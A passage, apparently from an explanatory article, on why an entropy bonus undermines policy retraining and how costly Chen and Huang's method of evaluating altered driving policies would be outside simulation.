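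The entropy bonus is partly responsible for retraining's poor result. Without it, always taking the same action would also be stable, because that action would earn 1 and the others nothing. With the bonus, exact retraining from that policy would lower the action's probability from 1 to 0.71, 0.53, 0.41 and so on towards 1/4.

Chen and Huang's method also needed far more information than a developer could usually collect. It ran for 401 rounds and evaluated 1,000 pairs of altered policies in each, for a total of about 800,000 evaluations. In the simulation each evaluation was a calculation, but a car manufacturer would have to deploy each altered policy and wait for other drivers to respond.
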